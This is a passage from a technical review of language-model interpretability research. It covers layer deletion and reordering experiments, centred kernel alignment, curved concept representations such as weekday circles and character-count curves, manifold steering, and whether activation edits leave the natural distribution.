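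Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the residual stream both for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts, but its output is a single word, which was missing from an automated description of its activations. Neurons can therefore respond to mixed inputs even if, as Shone and Dunlap found, they rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. However, the two read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, so they could have missed a second concept that has no word of its own.

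Tigges and colleagues tested written descriptions of neurons in a mixture-of-experts Qwen model. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time against random text, an easy comparison. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by switching it off. Some neurons were still genuinely polysemantic. On this evidence, neurons in current models are much more useful units than the 2023 results suggested.

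Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If single vectors roughly keep their meaning when moved between layers, whole states might too.

### Can a layer use another layer's input?

Layer surgery is a test of functional validity that uses states the model itself produced but delivers them to the wrong layer.

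Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, deleted single layers from a transformer and found that only the first was crucial, since deleting any other barely raised perplexity. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the test to eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using a million tokens. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy when one layer was deleted or two neighbours were swapped, and models with more layers were more robust. But changing the first layer was catastrophic, and swapping the last two was equally bad in Pythia, though mostly harmless in GPT-2.

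Their most informative comparison was between running layers in the order 1-2-4-3-5 and skipping layer 3 (1-2-4-5). In both cases layer 4 receives the output of layer 2, so the two differ only in whether layer 3 then runs on the output of layer 4. In the middle of the models, running layer 3 late did less damage than skipping it. A misplaced middle layer therefore still does useful work, which is better evidence that these layers share a format than the fact that a model survives a deletion.

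Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed many middle layers at once, mostly in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, without retraining it. They scored each version by its median over five benchmarks, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model. From most to least harmful, the changes were:

| Change to the middle layers | Input to each middle layer |
|---|---|
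| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | The output of an identical layer |
| Skip them | None, as they do not run |
| Run them in parallel and average the results | The same early state |
| Run them in reverse order | The output of the layer that normally follows |
| Run them in random order | The output of an arbitrary middle layer |
| Run them in parallel, average, and repeat three times | First the early state, then the previous average |

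The last two were close. Performance generally declined gradually as more layers were affected, except when the centre layer was repeated. Random order may do better than reverse order because it leaves, on average, half of all pairs of layers in their trained order, while reversal leaves none.

The gain from repeating the parallel pass has a simple possible explanation. If M layers all receive the state x, and layer i would add Δᵢ, then the average of their outputs is

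x + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

When the contributions of M layers are averaged, one pass adds only 1/M of their usual total, so it takes about M passes to reach the full amount. This fits the finding by Sun, Pickett and colleagues that the best number of passes grows roughly in proportion to M. They looped the layers to test a different explanation, that some layers contribute only after others have. Summing the contributions instead of averaging them would help separate the two explanations.

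Repeating the centre layer is worse than skipping layers because it pushes the stream out of the range that later layers normally receive. If the stream has length 10 and each layer adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it, five additions in mutually perpendicular directions turn the stream by about 24 degrees, whereas five in the same direction turn it by 45. When the centre layer was repeated in Llama, the states of successive layers drifted apart in cosine similarity, whereas with skipped layers the similarities followed the intact model's pattern.

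### How much does this robustness prove?

Some of the robustness may come from the change being small. If a layer's contribution is perpendicular to the stream and 20 percent as long, it turns the stream by only 11 degrees, well inside the 40-degree plateau that Heimersheim and Mendel found for random rotations in GPT-2 Small. A layer's contribution is not random, so losing it should matter more than a random push of the same length. One could measure how much more by replacing the contribution with a random vector of equal length.

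The sharp contrast between middle and outer layers may come partly from a few coordinates with massive activations. Sun, Pickett and colleagues suggested, based on cosine similarities between layers' states, that the beginning, middle and end of the model have separate representation spaces. In Llama 2 7B, the beginning and end consist of two layers each, and these include the MLPs that write and cancel the massive activations. Skipping the second layer would prevent these activations, which later attention heads rely on, and skipping the second-to-last layer would leave them in place at the output.

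The effect also depends on the task and the model. Nearly every change hurt performance on maths word problems most. In one example with a few layers running in parallel, Llama 2 7B set up the right calculations for the price of some clothes but calculated 42 × 3 as 142. Reordering layers hurt Pythia 6.9B more than Llama or Mistral. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads from Gemma 3 12B in different orders and measured its accuracy on reasoning tasks. Starting with heads that combine information from several components did more harm than removing heads at random, while starting with heads that mainly preserve information did the least harm. In related experiments on Qwen3, they found the heads that combine information mostly in the middle layers.

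Middle layers can usually accept each other's outputs as input, but they aren't interchangeable. Most tokens in ordinary text are fairly easy to predict, so an average over all tokens can hide the loss of a computation needed for only a few.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues used the deletion results, together with other measurements, to propose four stages of inference:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
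|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deletion is catastrophic, and attention concentrates on the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the context | Earlier studies find that probes improve here, but logit-lens predictions barely do |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
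| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates that are no longer needed | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

They identified prediction and suppression neurons from the weights alone. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect on every logit. Most of these effects are near zero for both kinds of neuron, but the few large ones are positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Prediction neurons began to appear around the middle of the models and were most common about 85 percent of the way through, while suppression neurons were most common in the final layers.

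They explain why deletions do so little harm by "ensembling", meaning that many neurons promote the same tokens, so the model can do without some of them. When they trained probes to predict whether a word would end in "-ing", probes that used several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it directly, because more inputs usually help a probe anyway.

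The halfway change agrees with what Csordás and colleagues found in much larger Llama models. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis, and say that their boundaries are fuzzy and that they are averages over many tokens. The stages don't closely match the bands of the Jacobian lens in Claude, where readable intermediate concepts persist until about 92 percent of the way through the model.

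### Comparing layers with centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers without running one on the other's output. It takes n inputs, records a state for each at both layers, and computes two n × n matrices, K and L, which hold the similarities between all pairs of inputs at each layer. In the linear version these are dot products of centred states. Then

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

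The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies the two centred similarity matrices entry by entry and sums the products, apart from a constant that cancels in CKA. CKA is therefore the cosine between these matrices. It is 1 if both layers arrange the inputs in the same way, even if their states differ in length or number of coordinates.

CKA can also compare two sets of inputs at one layer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues wrote the same pattern with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". CKA between the two versions was higher in the middle layers of Qwen3, which suggests that the representations there depended more on the pattern than on the words.

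However, CKA can be high for reasons that have nothing to do with shared content:

- Small samples inflate it. For two unrelated sets of random states with d coordinates, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). With d = 4,096, that is 0.80 for 1,000 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000. As with the participation ratio, leaving out each state's product with itself removes most of this bias.
- One long state can dominate it. Suppose 1,000 states of length 1 form two equal clusters, by topic at one layer and by language at another, and the two properties are unrelated. CKA is 0. Adding a single state of length 100, perpendicular to the others at both layers, raises it to 0.99. First tokens with massive activations can do exactly this.
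- Directions with little variance hardly count. CKA could almost entirely miss the removal of Claude's J-space, for example, despite the damage to two-step reasoning.

CKA can't replace skipping or reordering layers as a test of functional validity. Applying the same rotation to every state at a layer leaves the CKA between the original and rotated states at 1, but the next layer's weights stay the same, so its output could be useless. High CKA between neighbouring layers is also partly due to the residual stream, where each state is the previous state plus an update.

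### When the stream is not a plain sum

Some newer designs change the sum on which all of this rests. Attention residuals, which the developers of the Kimi models introduced, replace it with a weighted average. *Depth Memory* is one of several 2026 papers that build on them. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out the method, the input to layer ℓ is

αₗ,₀v₀ + αₗ,₁v₁ + … + αₗ,ₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

where v₀ is the embedding and the other vᵢ are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights come from a softmax over the scores q·RMSNorm(vᵢ), with a learned query q for each layer. A cheaper version first groups layers into blocks and averages over block totals. In *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), shorter vectors take over the scoring, which lowered both the computing cost and the validation loss.

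A layer's contribution then differs for each layer that reads it. The contributions also depend on one another, even before any normalisation, because the weights must sum to one. If three outputs have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the third is removed, the other two weights rise to 0.625 and 0.375. Swapping two layers also requires choosing whether each learned query moves with its layer or stays in its original position.

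Hyper-connections keep several residual streams side by side. If the n streams at one position are the rows of a matrix X, a sublayer F updates them by

X′ = AX + b F(cX)

The n weights in c mix the streams into one input, the n weights in b distribute the output among the streams, and the n × n matrix A mixes the streams with each other. Without limits on A, repeated multiplication over many layers can make the streams grow or vanish. DeepSeek's manifold-constrained hyper-connections therefore restrict A to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. Products of such matrices have the same property, and the mixing step leaves the average of the streams unchanged. The manifold in the name is this set of matrices, and the constraint doesn't require the activations to lie on a manifold.

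Models trained to reuse layers are another exception. Repeating the centre layer ruined Llama 2's performance, but Llama 2 was never trained to feed a layer's output back into the same layer. MoEUT shares weights across depth, so its layers are trained on states that have already passed through them. Csordás and colleagues tentatively suggest that it may use its layers more efficiently than a standard transformer.

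## What shapes do concepts form, and does the model use them?

The measurements so far pool activations from all kinds of text. Researchers also study how the model arranges the values of a single concept, such as the days of the week. They run many prompts containing each value, average the activations for each value, and plot the averages along the two or three directions in which they differ most. The averages often form a circle, an arc or a spiral. These plots don't show whether the model computes with the shape or whether the points between the averages mean anything, and researchers disagreed about both in 2026.

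### Weekdays on a circle

The simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents each concept as a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one direction. They call a feature irreducible if it cannot be split either into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other (a point at the far right must be at middle height) and both are nonzero for most points.

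To find such features, they grouped related sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, one group spans a plane in which the seven days of the week form a circle in calendar order. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and overwrote the day's position on the circle, and the answers changed accordingly. So later layers use the circle to identify the day in the prompt, but they may do the arithmetic some other way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

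### Character counts on a curve

Claude has to count characters to break fixed-width lines in the right place, although no token contains the count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model adds up token lengths and, early in the network, represents the total as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Attention heads then twist this curve to compare the count with the line width.

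A circle is enough to show how a twist can help. Place the count c at the angle ωc, so that x_c = (cos ωc, sin ωc), and place the line width w on the same circle. If a head's query and key matrices rotate the count by an angle δ, the dot product is

x_w · R(δ)x_c = cos(ω(w − c) − δ)

This peaks when w − c = δ/ω, in other words when a fixed number of characters remains. Several heads with different values of δ can together estimate the remaining space. Counts on a straight line would not allow this, because the product of two positive numbers grows with both and has no peak at a particular difference. (On a single circle, counts a full turn apart would coincide. A curve that winds through more dimensions avoids this.)

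In the last step, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the states where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues supported this account with causal interventions. This account may also explain why the Jacobian lens shows no numbers while Claude breaks lines correctly, since the model represents the count along a curve that needn't point towards any number word.

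Other models have similar curves, but a curve may not have its strongest causal effect in the layer where it looks clearest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 4B, the averages for successive character positions form a smooth spiral only around layers 18 to 22, much later than in Claude. But the corresponding directions have a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, where the plot looks like a line squashed at one end.

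*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to indentation, bracket depth and table rows. In Qwen3-4B, attention heads rearrange the indentation curve while keeping its order, as in the counting task. The curve for bracket depth needs no rearranging because the embeddings already place the tokens in order. Patching the three main directions of a curve made a probe much less accurate, while patching random directions had little effect. However, this test measures what a probe can read, not what the model does. Probe accuracy also dropped sharply for numerical size, which formed no clean curve.

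The model may also need more than the count curve to break lines correctly. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fine-tuned a model using the curve's geometry as a training signal, which reduced its line-breaking errors. Although the curve occupies only a few dimensions, patching the 1,024 directions that had changed most at layer 5 recovered only about 68 percent of the improvement.

### Beliefs in a triangle

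For weekdays and character counts, researchers found the shape first and explained it afterwards. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted a shape before looking for it. They trained small transformers on sequences from artificial sources with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a source keeps a list η of the probabilities of the hidden states and updates it after each token x:

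η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

The entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j.

Suppose a source has two hidden states. It emits "a" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, emits "b" otherwise, and switches state after each token with probability 0.1. An observer who starts out 50 percent confident that the source is in state A becomes 80 percent confident after seeing an "a", or 74 percent after allowing for a switch. A second "a" raises this to 84 percent, while a "b" instead lowers it to 43 percent. Each possible history therefore has its own point between 0 and 1, which is the probability the observer assigns to state A.

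With three hidden states, the beliefs lie in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. (Segments, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts are called simplexes.) One can calculate the points from the source alone, and in the main example they form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's final residual stream to the triangle, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. In another process, different beliefs can imply the same probabilities for the next token but not for later ones. For that process, they found the predicted geometry by combining activations from several layers.

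The linear map is a probe, so the result shows that the beliefs can be decoded but not that the model uses them. However, the shape was predicted in advance, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the projection.

### How word statistics can produce a circle

Real text has no known list of hidden states, but its statistics can produce similar shapes. *Symmetry in Language Statistics Shapes the Geometry of Model Representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to a regularity in how words occur together. For example, how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar.

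A small calculation shows why this gives a circle. Let s(d) be the dot product between the vectors of two weekdays that are d days apart, with s(0) = 1, s(1) = 0.6, s(2) = 0.3 and s(3) = 0.2. Apart from the mean, the main directions of these seven vectors come in pairs. Pair k gives day i the coordinates cos(2πki/7) and sin(2πki/7), up to scale, and the variance along each direction is proportional to

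λₖ = s(0) + 2s(1) cos(2πk/7) + 2s(2) cos(4πk/7) + 2s(3) cos(6πk/7)

Here λ₁ ≈ 1.25, λ₂ ≈ 0.44 and λ₃ ≈ 0.20. The first pair of directions accounts for 66 percent of the variance, and plotting the days along it puts them on a perfect circle. If all pairs of days were equally similar, the three λ values would be equal and no circle would stand out. For quantities that don't wrap around, such as ages, the first coordinate changes steadily from one end of the range to the other while the second falls and rises again, so the plot bends into an arc.

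Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, connect such shapes to distances between concept values. Suppose the cosine between two unit vectors is about 1 − ct²/2 when their concept values differ by a small amount t. Their squared distance is then 2 − 2cos ≈ ct², so each small step along the curve has length of about √c · t. Summed over many steps, distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, even where the straight-line distance has levelled off.

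The weekday calculation uses seven vectors, with no arithmetic and nothing between Monday and Tuesday. So a circle of averages isn't evidence that a model calculates by rotation, or that there is anything in the gaps between the days. Training statistics can't fully explain every shape, though. When a long prompt assigns unrelated words to the points of a grid and lists them in the order a random walk visits them, the model's representations of those words form a grid, even though the words had no such relation in training.

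### Moving along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether such curves affect behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and recorded the last-token state at layer 28 of 32. They reduced the states to 64 dimensions, averaged those with the same correct answer, and fitted a spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities.

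The distance between two lists of probabilities p and q was

d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. They then compared distances along the output curve with distances between the corresponding activations, measured either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

| Concept | Averages | Interpolated points per pair of averages | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure from natural outputs, curve / straight |
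|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 |
| Months | 12 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 |
| Letters | 24 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 |
| Ages | 91 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 |

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. For weekdays, the interpolated points outnumber the measured averages by 84 to 7. For ages, all the points are measured, but the distance between two of them along an open curve is the sum of the steps in between. If the steps along the two curves had unrelated lengths, each varying by 50 percent around its mean, the correlation over 91 ages would still be about 0.98. Most of the 0.999 therefore reflects a shared order and fairly even spacing. The straight-line figures also compare straight distances in one space with distances along a curve in the other, and using straight distances in both might give higher correlations.

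The steering experiments are more informative. For a path from state h₀ to state h₁, with curve positions u₀ and u₁, the two methods insert

straight line: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

along the curve: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

at 50 values of t between 0 and 1, where s converts a position on the curve into an activation. Along the curve, the probability moved through neighbouring answers in order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between distant answers, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. The last column of the table adds up how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. On average, the straight path strayed 2.8 times as far.

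Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that make the outputs follow the output curve. For weekdays, the resulting path had an R² of 0.77 with the activation curve, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The gap was similar for the other concepts, except that the R² for ages was only 0.47. However, they searched only the first 32 of the 64 dimensions in which they had fitted the activation curve, which makes agreement easier.

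Two features of the design favour steering along the curve over steering along a straight line. First, the spline passes exactly through the averages, so a path from Monday to Thursday has to visit the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. Straight segments joining each average to the next would do the same, so comparing the curve with them would be a fairer test of whether the curvature between averages matters. Second, steering along the curve changes only the 64 fitted dimensions of the activation, whereas straight-line steering replaces the whole activation with a mixture of averages. Some of the strange outputs could come from this loss of information about the prompt.

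### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues tested points between the averages. They used the same kind of spline through seven weekday averages, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, but edited the weekday's own token at layer 2 in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Equal steps around the ring had very unequal effects on the output, which hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. A plot of the total change therefore looks like a staircase.

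They also measured sensitivity with the Jacobian of the layer-28 state. In Llama, a push along the ring had 3.71 times as much effect between days as at a day. The ratio was 6.68 in Mistral 7B and 1.34 in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. In Llama, the seven regions of low sensitivity extend inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work linked low sensitivity to natural states, but the link was not reliable. The staircase is therefore better evidence that later layers treat the days as separate categories than that the states between them are unnatural.

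If the ring of weekdays were a continuous scale, a point between Monday and Tuesday would most naturally represent a time of day. Engels and colleagues found that phrases for early times shift a weekday's state towards the previous day, and phrases for late times shift it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift with clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases that don't describe a time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

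To test whether the model uses the shift, they had it complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day almost entirely in other directions.

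A point between two days does not seem to represent uncertainty about which day it is. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state at the full stop stayed close to the spoke of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, with no drift towards the other day.

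Gupta and colleagues tested natural text, using 32,799 short web passages that end in a weekday. In the raw data, states for the same day scatter by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 apart, so the gaps between days do not look empty. The team then replaced the final weekday in each passage with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven resulting states. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared. The context therefore mostly shifts the whole ring without rotating it, and the gaps are empty only when each state is measured from the centre of its own context's ring.

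### How far do the two results conflict?

| | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Edited layer (of 32) | 28 | 2 |
| Edited token | The last one, just before the answer | The weekday itself |
| Prompts | 49 weekday arithmetic questions | 140 ordinary sentences |
| Weekday averages on the curve | 7 | 7 |
| Other concepts | Months (12 averages), letters (24), ages (91) | None |
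| Response around the ring | Smooth | In steps |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from where the edit is made. Gupta and colleagues repeated their experiment on the arithmetic questions and got both results from the same prompts. The response was stepped when they edited the weekday token at layer 2 and smooth when they edited the last token at layer 28. The first edit changes the day in the question, while the second changes an answer that the model has nearly finished computing.

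A smooth response at layer 28 is weak evidence that a concept is continuous, because few layers remain to turn a gradual change into a sudden one. Suppose the scores of Monday and Tuesday depend almost linearly on the layer-28 state, and the log-odds of Tuesday over Monday rise evenly from −6 to 6 along a path. The probability of Tuesday then rises smoothly from 0.2 to 99.8 percent, whether or not the model produces the states in between.

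The remaining disagreement is about how to interpret the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues call it a core object in the model's representation, and it does describe which days the model represents as neighbours. Gupta and colleagues have good evidence against the stronger idea that points on the curve between the days are also meaningful to the model. Their evidence doesn't cover the last token of an arithmetic question, where uncertainty between two answers might naturally produce an intermediate state. It also doesn't cover ages, where 91 averages leave much smaller gaps. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays may be an unusually favourable case for finding separate states because there are only seven of them.

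### Concepts with real in-between values

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model represents a normal distribution, whose mean μ and standard deviation σ can take intermediate values. Llama 3.2 1B was given long lists of whole numbers drawn from such a distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the distribution. At layer 14, the states for means from 300 to 700 form one smooth curve, and the states for standard deviations from 20 to 200 form another. A suitable prompt can easily produce a state for an intermediate mean such as μ = 437, which is not the case for a point between Monday and Tuesday.

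Probes could distinguish nine values of the mean at every layer, with 87 percent accuracy at the first and 99 percent at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 worked only on nearby values, as would be expected if the values lie along a curve whose direction keeps changing.

Sarfati and colleagues then edited final-layer states to move the predicted mean from 300 towards 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. The predictions became much too spread out when the states moved along a straight line between the averages for 300 and 700, but stayed close to the intended distribution when the states followed the curve. An edit at the last layer can't test how later layers process the state, so this result has the same weakness as the weekday result at layer 28. The advantage of the curve is still easier to interpret here, because every point on it has a correct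 output.

In another experiment, the mean of the numbers switched from 300 to 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The model's states therefore leave the curve for σ = 100 during the adjustment, even without an edit. An edit that widens the predictions may also leave this curve and still land near a state that the model reaches by itself. Whether an edited state counts as off-manifold depends on whether one fits a single curve or the whole surface of means and standard deviations.

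Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar benefit in a small recurrent network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. When they moved the network's internal state in a straight line between the states for two car positions, the predicted frames showed a blurred car that then jumped to its destination. When they followed the fitted curve instead, the frames showed the car driving smoothly up the hill. Here too, the positions in between are natural, since the car passes through them.

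### When one direction is enough

A model may also ignore most of a curve. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The numbers lie on a curve at layer 13, but patching a single direction there is enough to change the comparison. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, which gives

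x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into an amount. A straight boundary in this plane separates the cases y₁ > y₂ and y₁ < y₂. MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers over limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these results into one overall answer.

When Hindupur and colleagues patched activations from a prompt with the numbers 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, not 60. So the model had stored the position of the larger number, then looked up the number at that position in the current prompt.

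This claim covers only comparison, and it is compatible with the work on line breaks. To tell which of two numbers is larger, a model needs only a quantity that grows with each number. To detect that exactly five characters remain, it needs a response that peaks when the difference is five, and a curve is useful for producing one.

Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, study both needs in a minimal model. It reads up to 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and reports the largest so far at each step. Attention uses the dot products of the number vectors E directly, and the output scores are dot products with a second set of vectors U. When the current number i is smaller than an earlier number j, attention must prefer j:

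Eᵢ · Eⱼ > Eᵢ · Eᵢ

This requires Eⱼ to be longer than Eᵢ, so the vectors must get longer as the numbers increase. The solution that uses the fewest dimensions puts all of them on one ray, Eᵢ = aᵢp, with aᵢ increasing. But the output scores are then aᵢ(p · Uⱼ), and the same j has the highest score for every i. The model could find the largest number but not output which number it is, so it needs at least one more direction.

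The trained model represents the order of the numbers separately from their identity. One direction contains 70 percent of the variance and follows the order, while in the remaining directions the representations form a curve that identifies each number. Patching only the order direction changed which token the model treated as the largest at 40 percent of the relevant positions, and changed the number it reported at fewer than 1 percent. Patching only the remaining directions changed the reported number at 92 percent, and changed which token was treated as the largest at fewer than 3 percent. Both patches had the intended effect even though they moved the state off the original curve.

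This is good evidence that respecting a whole manifold isn't always necessary, although it comes from a one-layer model built for the purpose. Probes can also mislead in this model. A linear probe predicted the numbers' values almost perfectly (R² = 0.981), but its direction had a cosine of only 0.216 with the direction that attention uses for ordering.

### Curved features in sparse autoencoders

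A sparse autoencoder describes activations with straight directions, so it has to approximate a curve with several of them. If n directions are spread evenly around a unit circle and only one feature can be active at a time, the largest error is sin(180°/n), which is 43 percent of the radius for 7 features and 16 percent for 20. With two active features, the autoencoder can rebuild every point exactly, but training also penalises the sum of feature strengths. At the midpoint between two neighbouring directions, that sum is 1.41 for 4 features and 1.01 for 20, so the penalty pushes training toward many narrow features rather than a few broad ones.

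Each feature then responds most strongly at one place on the curve and less on either side. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds these hill-shaped responses to position in a line. It also finds that automatic labels often fail to describe what the features do in counting. A label based on one feature's strongest examples covers only a short stretch of the curve, which helps explain why.

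*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes a method that groups features by statistical dependencies in when they are active. It then examines the space each group spans to find the whole shape, since a single feature covers only a fragment. The method found several such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B without anyone specifying them in advance. Goodfire doubts that processing the features afterwards is the most efficient approach and is developing new architectures.

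Sparse autoencoders can recover curved features, but only in pieces that someone has to reassemble. Editing one piece as if it were a separate concept can have unexpected results. For example, if the seven days of the week form a circle, adding the full "Wednesday" direction to a Monday state gives a vector that points exactly at Tuesday and is about 25 percent too long.

### Does post-training rotate the shapes?

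A shape may also point in different directions in different contexts. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied two quantities in Llama 3.1 70B: surprise (how low a probability the model had assigned to the token it just read) and entropy (how spread out its next-token predictions are). They grouped layer-21 states by the value of each quantity and averaged each group. The averages form ordered curves, both in the base model reading web text and in the chat model reading its own replies.

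The two models' curves lie in almost perpendicular directions, since the cosine between the centred averages for matching values is close to zero at all 80 layers. Centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotation, gives 0.2 to 0.5, so the curves have partly similar shapes.

This comparison changes the model, the format and the author of the text together, so it can't establish that post-training rotates the curves. As a control, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the chat model and the format fixed and replaced the model's replies with those of a small Qwen model. The curves for the chat model's own replies and for the substituted replies were nearly as perpendicular to each other as the curves in the first comparison. This suggests that the rotation depends mainly on whether the model is reading its own text, and much less on post-training. A curve fitted to web text may therefore steer the model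 in the wrong direction once it is writing its own reply.

The two quantities also differ in whether the model uses their curves. Moving the state to any point on the entropy curve derived from the model's own replies barely changed the entropy of the output. Moving it along the surprise curve lowered the output's entropy towards the low-surprise end and raised it towards the high-surprise end.

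## Do edited activations leave the natural distribution, and when does that matter?

Most claims about which parts of an activation a model uses rest on editing one part, seeing the output change as predicted, and inferring that this part does the same job in the unedited model. Engels and colleagues, for example, overwrote a weekday's position on a circle, and the model's answers changed accordingly. The inference is valid only if later layers process the edited activation as they process natural ones. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(z − 5), and z never exceeds 3 on real text. An edit that raises z to 8 switches the neuron on, and if the neuron's output happens to favour the predicted answer, the experiment succeeds even though this neuron is never active on real text.

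Replacing the states at every position of a layer with those from another prompt that has the same number of tokens avoids leaving the natural distribution. From that layer on, the model computes exactly what it would for the other prompt, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?*. But this edit can't show which part of the state matters. Narrower edits can, but they combine parts of different states, and those parts may never occur together on real text.

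### How far do common edits move a state?

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that even two natural states can combine into an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take c + (r, 0) as the source and c + (0, r) as the target, both on the edge of the disc. Copying the source's first coordinate into the target gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

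√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

In general, a set contains all its patched states only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

The proof shows that some patches leave the disc, but not how many. If we draw the source and target uniformly from the disc, about 10 percent of patches land outside. If natural states occupy only the rim, nearly all patches do.

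Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence that three common methods cause in language models:

| Method | Edit | Edited states |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Add the difference between the average states of two conditions | Llama 3 8B Instruct, 100 contexts at four token positions |
| SAE reconstruction | Replace the state with the autoencoder's version of it | Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 25, 2,000 states |
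| Distributed alignment search | Replace a learned part of the state with its value from another prompt | A model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 states |

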